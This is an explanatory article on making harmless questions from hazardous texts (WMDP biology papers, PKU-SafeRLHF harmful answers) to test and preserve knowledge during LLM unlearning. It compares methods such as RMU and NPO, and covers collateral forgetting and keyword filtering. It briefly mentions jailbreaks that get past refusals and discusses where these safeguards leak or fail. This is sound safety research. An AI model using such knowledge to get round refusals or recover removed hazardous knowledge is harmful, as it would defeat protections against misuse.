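# Making Harmless Training Questions from Hazardous Texts for Machine Unlearning

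## Why unlearning needs harmless data close to the removed topic

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) traces the idea to a 2015 proposal by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang to remove the influence of particular training data from a system. Privacy law drove much of the early work, since a person who invokes the European "right to be forgotten" may want their details removed from models as well as databases.

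Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, gave unlearning another use. They learn from enormous quantities of web text, some of which would help a person make a weapon or break into a network. Developers normally train a model to refuse requests for such help, but the model still has the knowledge, and people keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that no prompt can retrieve it. It is doubtful whether today's methods achieve this. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning where context matters, calls the technique "a candidate, not a settled solution", because current methods may only obscure the knowledge. A survey from January, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), similarly concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods give up some practicality, completeness or robustness.

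### Two sets of text and one loss

An unlearning run needs two collections of text, a forget set that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that preserves the model's other knowledge while the weights change. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. It used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained a model on all of them. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the others. Because the authors are invented and appear nowhere else, a second model trained without the forget set shows how the first should behave after unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal by that second model, so an unlearned model should behave as if it had only ever seen the retain set.

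Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology, and retraining a large model without them would cost far too much. The forget set is therefore only a sample that represents the topic. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) allows its examples to come from outside the model's training data. The retain set is also a sample, but it has to represent everything else the model knows, which is hard for any dataset. To unlearn harmful answers, Yao and colleagues used TruthfulQA as the retain set, a test with 817 questions built around popular misconceptions.

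Most methods then adjust the weights to minimise a sum of two terms. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, write the general form as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_f,y_f)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(y_f\mid x_f;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_r,y_r)\sim D_r}\big[\ell_r(y_r\mid x_r;\theta)\big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, D_f for the forget set, D_r for the retain set, x for a prompt and y for a response. The forget term ℓ_f gets smaller as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain term ℓ_r gets larger as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain term counts. Only the retain term protects knowledge, and it directly protects only what the retain set contains. Any other knowledge survives because it resembles something in the retain set or because it is far enough from the forget set to be unaffected.

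Methods differ in what they put into the two terms. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025), the source of the question-making procedure, tested four methods. Two use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The KL divergence is the average, over all these words, of the logarithm of the ratio of the original model's probability to the new model's, with each word weighted by its probability under the original model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the new model gives less probability to words that the original favoured.

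LLMU, the method of Yao and colleagues, starts from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a text less probable. LLMU also trains the model to answer forget-set prompts with random, unrelated responses, and it penalises KL divergence from the original model on the retain set. Ko and colleagues describe the KL penalty as ordinary training on the retain set, but Yao and colleagues had tried ordinary training there and found that it preserved normal performance poorly. GAKL keeps the gradient ascent and the KL penalty but omits the random responses.

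NPOGD replaces gradient ascent, which has a serious flaw. Its loss has no floor, so the push against a text stays strong long after the model has forgotten it. Zhang and colleagues watched models slide into gibberish this way, and called the failure catastrophic collapse. Their negative preference optimization uses a different forget term:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

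The fraction is the current model's probability of producing a forget-set response divided by the original model's, and β is a positive constant. As the fraction approaches zero, the loss does too, and the push fades. GD stands for gradient descent, which here means ordinary training on the retain set.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the activations that pass between a network's layers. On forget-set texts, it pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction and increases their magnitude until the later layers can no longer use them. On retain-set texts, it penalises the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones.

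### What RMU removed along with the hazard

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced RMU and a test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Because a public test of actual weapon-making knowledge would have helped people who want to misuse it, the paper sorts knowledge into three levels. The lowest level is basic knowledge that a model should keep, such as "Mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". The middle level is specialist knowledge, such as expert-level virology, that is a precursor, neighbour or component of something dangerous. WMDP tests this middle level, and unlearning is supposed to remove it. The highest level is the real hazards, which the paper left out of the benchmark.

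The middle level is therefore a proxy, and the scheme depends on the top level being removed along with it. Li and colleagues had some evidence that this happens. They withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. Separating the middle level from the bottom one was harder.

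On the headline numbers RMU did very well. It cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a general exam that spans dozens of school and university subjects, accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An earlier announcement by the Center for AI Safety, *The WMDP Benchmark*, had described general accuracy as "nearly untouched" under CUT, the method that RMU replaced. The results for single subjects are less comfortable. Li and colleagues give them for three open models, in percent correct before and after RMU:

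| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Two of the three models score about as well as random guessing on introductory virology, and all three lose at least 20 points in computer security. College biology, which is further from the forget set, loses at most five points. The MMLU total barely changes because it averages over dozens of subjects, and only two of them drop sharply. Li and colleagues point this out and conclude that RMU "unlearns too much". Some of the loss may have been deliberate, because a virology exam can include questions that belong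 to WMDP's middle level, and we can't tell from the total how many of the lost answers were meant to be removed.

Li and colleagues' choice of retain set partly explains the result. They used Wikitext, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. They had also compiled retain sets on general biology and computing, but left them out because RMU worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the forget text. This left very little in the training data to mark the boundary between the virology a student learns and the dangerous kind. With Wikitext, they write, RMU "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain". Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set determines what a method really forgets, because it should in principle cover every fact outside the target. They add that existing datasets mark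 this boundary only coarsely.

### How the damage spreads

Collateral forgetting is the loss of knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, counts only losses that retraining without the forget set would have avoided. Even by this stricter definition, several unlearning methods caused systematic losses on examples close to the forget set.

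In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how the damage to language models falls off with distance from the removed text. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, spread over ten topics, and ran unlearning separately on each set. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity to 5.20 times its old value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42 times on passages about different topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods they tried, although the two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set by no more than 65%.

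It is less clear how much this affects the model's answers. Su and colleagues tested one combination of model and method with multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The order is the same, but accuracy fell only slightly more on the same topic than on other topics. The test also used gradient ascent without a retain term, so it is better evidence of how damage spreads without one than of how much damage a good retain set could prevent.

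Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, found another kind of damage from RMU. Their RMU model scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4% when they put a WMDP example before each question. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the model correctly answered chlorophyll. When the same question followed a preface containing words such as "biosecurity", it answered "This is a saaaa". Part of the drop may come from the distraction of an irrelevant preface, since even the method that Ling and colleagues designed to prevent the problem fell to 43.0%. But RMU lost about twice as much, and a nurse or a biology teacher will naturally use such words in a harmless question.

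### Adjacent knowledge and knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues use the term "adjacent knowledge" for the harmless knowledge that unlearning puts at risk because it shares words or concepts with the forget set. The link can be superficial. If a text in the forget set describes mixing something dangerous, a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen is adjacent to it because they share a verb.

When a model loses something it should have kept, Ko and colleagues speak of a knowledge hole. They apply the term to the question that reveals the loss, and they set four conditions:

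1. The question is valid and well formed.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set contains no information that would answer it.

The first condition excludes nonsense prompts, which any model would answer poorly, and the second excludes things the model never knew. The fourth separates accidental losses from intended ones, because the model was supposed to lose any answer that the forget set contains. A total virology score mixes the two. Ko and colleagues found many questions that met all four conditions, and the unlearned model answered some of them with gibberish where the original model had answered well.

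Conditions 2 and 3 refer to a particular model before and after a particular unlearning run. Conditions 1 and 4 need only the question and the forget set, so a developer can check them before unlearning begins. Ko and colleagues wrote such questions mainly as a test, but being able to check these conditions early suggests a second use. A harmless question close to the forget set could go into the retain set, as the kind of example that Wikitext did not provide. However, none of the four conditions directly addresses danger, so a question can satisfy all of them and still ask for something that a careful developer would want to keep out of a training set.

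The procedure starts with a source text, usually a sample from the forget set. A language model picks out technical terms in the text. A model then writes general questions about those terms, asking only for a definition, an ordinary use or some context. A filter drops questions that are unclear or that a text in the forget set could help to answer. Developers can ask a model the remaining questions before and after unlearning to see what it has lost, or add them with good answers to the retain set for the next run.

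## Choosing source texts and extracting terms

A general question can only be about a term in the source text, so the choice of source texts largely determines what the questions cover. Ko and colleagues used short harmful answers for three unlearning methods and research papers for the fourth. A model extracts very different terms from these two kinds of text.

### Harmful answers and research papers

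For LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, Ko and colleagues took 50 harmful samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and chatbot answers that researchers at Peking University labelled for safety. The samples cover drug abuse, weapons, banned substances and similar topics. For RMU, they took 200 samples from the biology forget corpus that Li and colleagues compiled for WMDP.

The 50 answers were the entire forget set for LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, so questions made from them can cover every text in it. The 200 papers were less than 1% of the biology forget corpus, so their questions draw on only a small part of it. Ko and colleagues did no unlearning with these papers, because they tested an RMU model that Li and colleagues had already released.

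In a PKU-SafeRLHF sample, someone asks for help with something dangerous and a chatbot gives it in a short answer. The whole sample is harmful, but its individual words are often ordinary. One worked example in Ko and colleagues' extraction instruction starts from a text about building a weapon, and the first term extracted is "pipe". The danger comes from how the text combines ordinary things, so none of it remains when a model uses only that word to write a question about what pipes do in plumbing.

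Most of the text in the research papers is harmless. Li and colleagues added papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to the forget corpus because they had used them to write WMDP's biology questions. They included each paper in full, even if a question drew on only a few lines, so the corpus also contains background, laboratory methods and statistics. Ko and colleagues say that it contains "extensive benign text", and they suspect that this is why the overlap check later removed most of their biology questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that Li and colleagues did not publish which question came from which paper. This makes it hard for anyone outside the project to mark the passages behind the questions.

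Li and colleagues were more selective with their cybersecurity corpus than with their biology corpus. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for hacking-related keywords, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detail it gave on offensive techniques, and kept only passages that scored 9 or higher. They describe no such rating for the biology papers, so a term from those papers may come from a paragraph about an ordinary topic such as cell culture.

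### The size of the corpora and who can get them

O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in the biology forget corpus and 66,360 in a companion corpus on general biology. Li and colleagues compiled the companion corpus as a possible retain set. They sampled papers across the categories of biology, left out any already in the forget corpus, and used keywords to exclude papers on WMDP's topics.

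That last step, keyword filtering, can easily drop a harmless paper about vaccination because it contains a word that also appears in dangerous work. The general corpus therefore has the least text where its vocabulary would be closest to the forget set's, which is also where unlearning does the most damage. Harmless questions about terms from the forget papers could replace some of what the filter removed.

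The forget corpus is available only on request. In November 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create WMDP, used a request form to ask applicants for their name, email address and institutional affiliations, and for the name and affiliation of every collaborator who might have access. Academic researchers had to include their principal investigator. Applicants agreed not to share the dataset with anyone else without explicit permission. They could expect to receive it within 24 hours, which suggests a light check. O'Brien and colleagues pointed researchers to an application page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The Center for AI Safety still listed the corpus there in June 2026, under its *WMDP Benchmark*, with about 24,500 rows.

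The papers are published research, so the restriction protects the selection more than the contents. A list of the 24,453 papers that specialists associate with biological threats would save a malicious reader a lot of searching. SecureBio's form covers redistribution of the dataset but does not mention terms or questions derived from it, so a developer who wants to publish such questions would have to ask SecureBio.

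### From texts to terms to questions

Ko and colleagues fixed the number of terms per text in advance and asked for one question about each term, so the totals before filtering are simple products:

| Source texts | Texts | Terms from each | Questions before filtering | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmful answers | 50 | 4 | 200 | Testing LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD |
| WMDP biology forget papers | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | Testing RMU |
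| Wikitext entries | 400 | 2 | 800 | Starting points for a wider search on RMU |

Unlike the other questions, the Wikitext questions were meant to be close to the retain set. Ko and colleagues needed them because they also trained a model to search for failures further from the forget set, and they started that search from a mixture of questions close to each set. For LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, they could use the 817 TruthfulQA questions unchanged as the ones close to the retain set. RMU's retain set was Wikitext, which is prose, so it had to go through the same extraction as the harmful texts. Ko and colleagues give the sample as 800 entries in one place and 400 in another. The smaller number must be right if each entry gave two terms, as the instruction required.

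Extracting a fixed number of terms covers the two main sources very unevenly. Four terms may include most of the important nouns in a short answer, but five terms from a research paper leave out nearly all of its vocabulary, so the result depends heavily on which five the model chooses. Ko and colleagues name the models that judged answers and filtered questions, but not the one that extracted the terms. Another team following the same instruction with a different model could get a noticeably different set of terms.

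The biology terms would also be hard to check afterwards. The instruction for the harmful answers has the model list its four terms before writing the questions, so a reviewer can check the terms separately. The instruction for the biology papers requires only five questions about terms in the text, so the model extracts terms and writes questions in one step, without producing a separate list.

The questions from both sources covered a broad range of topics. Ko and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to group the questions that survived filtering. Those from the harmful answers fell into ten groups, including chemical safety, drug regulation and even cooking. Those from the biology papers fell into eight, from cancer treatment to food safety. The questions from the harmful answers were more repetitive. They scored 0.58 on a measure of how little questions share runs of three to five words, where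 1 means no overlap, while the biology questions scored 0.71. Fifty answers about drugs and weapons probably share many words, and asking about each word in a similar way would add to the repetition.

### Terms on the boundary

The biology instruction also includes a preference for terms on the boundary between general biology and expert-level virology or bioweapons. The instruction for harmful answers has no equivalent. This preference closely follows Li and colleagues' levels of hazard, in which a model should keep general biology and lose expert virology. A boundary term would be one that both a biology student and a specialist in dangerous viruses have reason to use.

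The main argument for such terms is that unlearning does the most damage there, as the virology scores after RMU showed. Li and colleagues also examined one of their three models, Yi-34B, and found that its activations on general texts from their unused retain sets were roughly the same as before unlearning, even though the training had used only Wikitext to preserve them. Questions about photosynthesis or digestion would probably have revealed little damage to that model. If a tester can ask only five questions per paper, it makes sense to ask about topics where the model is likely to fail.

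Boundary terms, which belong equally to a textbook and a weapons programme, make failures hard to interpret. When an unlearned model can't explain one, it is unclear whether unlearning went too far or worked as intended. The overlap check can settle some of these cases by dropping questions that the forget set would help to answer, but this removes many questions. Boundary terms are also harder to ask about safely because a full answer is more likely to include specialist detail, which matters if the questions are used for training.

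Training on boundary terms raises a further objection. Li and colleagues left their general biology papers out of RMU's retain set because they thought text so close to the forget set would reteach the model what it was supposed to unlearn. Boundary terms are as close to the forget set as harmless text can get. But Li and colleagues were considering whole papers, and a short definition contains much less that a model could relearn from. They also published the unused retain sets in the hope that later methods would make better use of them, so they evidently saw the difficulty as a limit of RMU that others might overcome.

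It is unclear how many of the terms were on the boundary. Ko and colleagues' instruction doesn't define the boundary, and two of its four examples, about the autoimmune disease lupus and the US National Agricultural Workers Survey, have little to do with bioweapons. The wide spread of topics in the finished set also suggests that the model applied the preference loosely. Ko and colleagues did not compare boundary terms with other terms from the same papers, so we can't know from their results whether the preference helped. It seems well suited to a test, where a doubtful question does little harm and can be thrown away, but less suited to a retain set, where every question changes the model.

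### Extracting terms in order to remove them

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had already extracted terms from a forget set, but with the opposite aim. They tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. They picked out expressions peculiar to the books, replaced them with generic ones, and trained the model towards the continuations that the generic versions produced. This approach suits a fictional world because a word like "Hogwarts" has hardly any use outside it, so forgetting the word has little effect on how the model handles other text.

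Biology has few words of that kind. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by extracting terms from the same WMDP papers and measuring how well the terms identified hazardous documents. They wanted to remove such documents from a model's training data so that it would not learn dangerous knowledge in the first place. There were hundreds of millions of documents, too many for a large model to read, so they wanted a list of words for a simple text search.

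O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the forget papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and asked it for the specialist terms in each, such as organisms, compounds and laboratory methods. They told it to skip ordinary English and words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown". In a second pass, the same model classified each term separately as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. They withheld the criteria for this classification but printed a random sample of 100 terms from the finished list.

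The last step was a frequency threshold. O'Brien and colleagues counted how often each term occurred in the forget papers and in the general biology papers, and kept it only if the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. If n_F(t) and n_G(t) are the numbers of forget papers and general papers that contain a term t, the condition amounts to

$$\frac{n_F(t)}{n_F(t)+n_G(t)} \ge 0.4$$

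They chose the threshold of 0.4 by testing different values on held-out documents. This threshold is fairly mild. The general corpus is about 2.7 times as large as the forget corpus, so a term equally common in both would already score about 0.27. A term could pass even if most of the papers that used it were harmless.

This left 6,178 terms, about one for every two and a half papers. The list flagged any document that contained at least two of them. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on WMDP's texts and on versions that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The list flagged 98% of the target documents (recall), but only 58% of the documents it flagged were targets (precision). Together with the overall accuracy of 69%, these figures imply that it flagged slightly more than half of the harmless documents.

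When O'Brien and colleagues added ordinary web pages to the test, precision dropped to 44%. Part of that drop came from taking the pages from those the list had already flagged, so every harmless page counted as a false alarm. A more useful figure is the share of flagged pages that contained the knowledge they wanted to remove. They collected about 75,000 flagged pages and had Llama 3.3 70B read each one in full. It judged that about 8,500, or 11%, contained that knowledge, even though they had told it to count borderline cases. So a web page with two specialist terms from a list designed to find biological threats still had about a nine in ten chance of being harmless.

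The sample of 100 terms helps explain these false alarms. It includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", all of which had passed both rounds of review and the frequency threshold. These terms are common in papers about viruses and immunity generally, including those about dangerous viruses. A second filter, a small trained classifier applied to the documents the list had flagged, also flagged some of the harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few documents that both filters had flagged and found a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, and a programmer's request for help with protecting code.

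O'Brien and colleagues could tolerate such mistakes because they had so much text that losing a harmless page made almost no difference. Their strictest version removed every document that the list flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining data, and they saw no harm to unrelated abilities.

Someone making harmless questions wants ordinary terms. The second pass and the frequency threshold were meant to discard words common to all of biology, which are the easiest to ask about harmlessly. Ko and colleagues needed no equivalent of either step. The low precision of O'Brien and colleagues' list is good evidence that a forget corpus of research papers contains many such words and that a model can extract them in large numbers.

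A harmless-looking term is weak evidence that a question is safe, just as two specialist terms are weak evidence that a document is dangerous. For example, "inactivated vaccine" can appear in a schoolbook definition or in a request for laboratory detail. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole question and its intended answer.

### Shared words and shared knowledge

A question about a term from the forget set shares at least a word with it, but may not share much knowledge. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) noticed this difference in *SHRED* while testing an unlearning method that needs no retain set. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions by only three to five points, while RMU had lowered the same model's score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Hu and colleagues wondered whether the forget corpora contained the answers at all.

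For each WMDP question, they searched the matching forget corpus for words from the correct answer, using only words of seven or more letters and excluding very common ones. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions and 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. When they searched for words from the questions instead, they almost always found a match, because such words are common in all sorts of text.

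Hu and colleagues then read the first five cybersecurity matches closely. Four were coincidences. In one, the answer concerned an address in a computer's memory, while the corpus document was about the hardware address that identifies a device on a network. In another, "special" in the answer had matched "specially" in a document on an unrelated subject. Only one document would help with its question, and only by analogy. From this they estimate that the corpus covers the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One-fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, so the estimate is slightly high, and a sample of five supports only a rough guess.

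The biology figure, 92.9%, is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues did not inspect any of those matches, so we can't tell how many are accidental. The biology corpus has over 24,000 papers, compared with 1,000 cybersecurity documents, which gives a word far more chances to appear by accident. But it also includes papers that Li and colleagues used to write the questions, so many of the matches should be real.

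Ko and colleagues' procedure can make use of coincidental matches, because a shared word is enough to make a question adjacent. Ling and colleagues' experiment with prefaces suggests that a shared word can also be enough to cause trouble. A question that shares only a word with the forget set is also the clearest kind of test, because the model was clearly not supposed to lose the answer. But word matching is not a suitable way to decide whether a forget text could help to answer a question, because coincidental matches would lead it to reject many questions that have no real connection with the text.

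Hu and colleagues' result also suggests a limit to extracting terms from the forget set alone. They think RMU lowers cybersecurity scores so much because it disrupts the model's grasp of the whole field, including material the forget set doesn't cover. If they are right, some of the harmless knowledge at risk involves terms that never appear in the forget set, so questions based on extracted terms would miss it.

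## Turning terms into general questions

After a model extracts the terms, it writes a question about each one. Ko and colleagues published two instructions for this step, one for the harmful answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and one for the biology papers. The instructions restrict the questions in quite different ways.

### The two instructions

The instruction for the harmful answers tells the model to restate the request and the source text, then state whether the request is safe and, separately, whether the text is safe. If the model finds the request safe, it lists four terms and writes one question about each. A question may ask for the term's definition, usage or context, but must leave out harmful or sensitive details. The instruction also includes two worked examples and wording meant to keep the model from refusing. Ko and colleagues used almost the same instruction for Wikipedia entries,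 without the worked examples.

Both safety judgements come before the model writes any questions, so neither can catch a harmful one. The rule about harmful details applies to the questions, but no step has the model check them against it. Restating a harmful text also copies some of it into the model's intermediate output, which is another way hazardous material can leak.

The biology instruction is much shorter. It requires five safe questions on general biology that language models "should be able to answer". It gives four examples instead of limiting the questions to definition, usage or context. Two ask for definitions ("What is cytomegalovirus (CMV)?" and the same question about the autoimmune disease lupus). The other two ask what a particular protein does in bacteria and why the US National Agricultural Workers Survey is significant.

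Requiring questions that a model should be able to answer limits their difficulty but does little to keep them safe. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B could answer most of WMDP's biosecurity questions, and the purpose of RMU was to make it fail them. The instruction therefore relies mainly on its four examples and on the words "general" and "safe", which it doesn't define, to exclude hazardous questions.

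### What the restriction keeps out

A harmful answer is usually dangerous because of how it combines ordinary things. Writing one question per term separates each term from the steps around it, so no question covers how two terms go together.

Asking for a definition removes more of the hazardous detail. A good answer to "What is cytomegalovirus (CMV)?" would explain that it is a common herpesvirus, that most healthy people who carry it have no symptoms, and that it can be serious for newborns and people with weak immune systems. Answering the question does not require describing a procedure or giving quantities. Similarly, a definition of lupus would cover what the immune system does and which parts of the body the disease affects.

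The answer to the survey question needs context, because a bare definition ("a survey of farm workers") would be correct but nearly useless. A fuller answer would cover who runs the survey, what it asks and what researchers do with the results. None of this is sensitive, and writing a few sentences tests the model better than writing a few words.

This separation works best when the terms are short. Ko and colleagues' instructions set no limit on the length of a term, and a long phrase can contain part of a procedure. In a text about baking, "yeast" is only an ingredient, but "overnight cold fermentation" includes a step, a temperature and a duration. Even a question that only asks for a definition of the longer phrase would lead to an answer that explains how to do something.

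The separation also weakens if the questions from one text stay together. Each question names one term, but four consecutive questions from the same harmful text name four things that the text combined. This grouping reveals much less than the text does, and shuffling the questions would remove most of that information. However, a developer who published each question's source would restore the grouping.

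### Hard cases

Defining some terms means describing a procedure. A definition of pasteurisation, for example, has to mention heating, and a careful one for milk might add that 72°C for 15 seconds is enough. Mixtures have a similar problem, because defining a vinaigrette more or less means giving the recipe. If a source text concerns a dangerous method or mixture, an accurate definition could contain some of the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. A question about the term's history or legal status might still be safe. The instruction for harmful answers allows such a question under "context", but leaves that choice to the model.

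"Usage" is looser than "definition". Asking about usage works well for a term with many ordinary uses, such as "pipe", but if a term's best-known use is harmful, the question leads back to the subject of the source text. The worked examples mostly avoid this by naming a legitimate setting, such as plumbing or agriculture, which greatly narrows the question. But the rule doesn't require a setting, so this protection depends on the model imitating the examples. The biology instruction has no worked examples of this kind, although its requirement that questions be general and safe should have some of the same effect.

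The protein example, a question about the role of thioredoxin reductase 2 (abbreviated to TRX2) in bacterial cell mechanisms, is general only in a loose sense. Thioredoxin reductases help keep other proteins in a working chemical state. The question is harmless, but it is closer to a biochemistry exam question than to a request for a definition, and few people outside the field could answer it. It may also contain a mistake, since Trx2 is usually short for thioredoxin 2, a different protein. A model might answer it badly because unlearning removed some knowledge, because the model never had that knowledge, or because the protein's name is ambiguous. If an example in the instruction has these problems, some of the 1,000 questions written in imitation of it probably do too.

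Even a well-written question doesn't determine how much detail the answer contains. A model asked what a virus is can stop after two sentences or continue for a page about how laboratories grow it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way of training models to handle risky requests in which safety is judged by what the model writes instead of by the intent behind the prompt, partly because prompts with both good and bad uses are hard to classify. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark of such prompts, found that models' answers were sometimes unsafe even when they were abstract, and that small changes in wording could change how the models behaved. Its prompts were more sensitive than a question about lupus, but a general question still doesn't guarantee a harmless answer, and anyone who trains on these questions has to train on answers as well.

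### From a question to a training example

A tester can give a model a question alone and score the reply. A retain set also needs a response to each question for the model to learn from or preserve. Yao and colleagues accept any response to a harmless prompt, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

There are two common ways to train on such a pair, and Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested methods of both kinds. Ordinary training makes the given answer more probable. The alternative keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the original model. For a question x and an answer y, the two losses are

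$$-\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log h_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(h_{\theta^o}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,h_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$$

Here y_i is the answer's i-th token (a word or part of a word), y_{<i} is everything in the answer before it, h_θ gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and h_θ° gives those of the original model.

Suppose the answer begins "Lupus is an autoimmune disease". After the words "Lupus is an", ordinary training raises the probability of "autoimmune". The KL loss instead trains the model to keep its original probabilities for every possible next word, including reasonable alternatives such as "illness" or "inflammatory".

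Both sums run over the tokens of an answer, so the KL loss needs an answer too, even though its targets come from the original model. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this kind of KL penalty the standard choice in gradient-based unlearning. Its version sums over a whole retained text without separating prompt from response. A developer could compute that version on a question alone, but this would mostly preserve the model's ability to predict how questions are worded, rather than the knowledge at risk.

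Errors in the answers matter less with the KL loss than with ordinary training. Ordinary training teaches the model any error in an answer, whereas the KL loss only trains it to continue from the error as the original model would have. The KL loss does not help when an answer is hazardous, because it then preserves the original model's predictions at each point in the hazardous passage.

Ko and colleagues tried both kinds of training on their questions, but they don't state where the answers came from. The original model is the most likely source, because they had already collected its answers to score them. On the questions left after filtering, a judge model rated the accuracy of those answers at 4.69 out of 5 for the PKU-SafeRLHF questions and 4.85 for the biology questions. But Ko and colleagues could also have had a stronger model write new answers, or used only some of the original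 ones.

They also don't specify which model wrote the questions, saying only that they used "an LLM". A label on the worked examples attributes them to ChatGPT, which hints at an OpenAI model. This is weak evidence, since they could have pasted ChatGPT's output into a prompt for another model.

The lack of information about the answers is the more serious gap. When Ko and colleagues trained an unlearned model on their questions, some of its harmful behaviour returned. Without seeing the answers, we can't tell whether something in them helped bring it back, or whether harmless answers would have had the same effect.

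A template in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) avoids this uncertainty by having a model write each question together with its answer. The model writes 20 pairs at a time about a concept related to the one being unlearned, with answers of one word or a few words. Short answers leave little room for dangerous detail, and a reviewer can check them quickly. They can preserve a fact, but they contain too little text to do much for the ability to explain something in a paragraph, which Ko and colleagues' questions require.

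The question form also has an advantage in training. Yao and colleagues found that the format of the retain set matters a good deal. If the forget set consists of questions and answers while the retain set consists of book text, a model can learn to behave differently based on format alone, without really unlearning the topic. They chose TruthfulQA as their retain set partly because it has the same format as PKU-SafeRLHF. General questions with answers also have that format, and they are much closer to the forget set in subject. The advantage may not carry over to the biology papers, which are continuous prose, like the Wikitext that RMU used to preserve other knowledge. Adding questions to that retain set would make the two sets less alike in format. However, Yao and colleagues observed this shortcut with gradient ascent, and RMU might not allow it.

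### What definitions leave untested

A definitional question is a fairly easy test. If a model responds to "What is lupus?" with gibberish, it can hardly help a nurse with a lupus patient. But a good definition is much weaker evidence that the model can still use the concept.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in seven models that had not undergone unlearning. The researchers asked each model to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed about 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and about as often to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled in a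 poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

The third task was to decide whether an example fitted the concept. The reported failure rate of 0.55 is double the share of wrong answers, scaled so that random guessing would score 1. The models were therefore wrong about 27% of the time, which is still high for concepts they had just defined.

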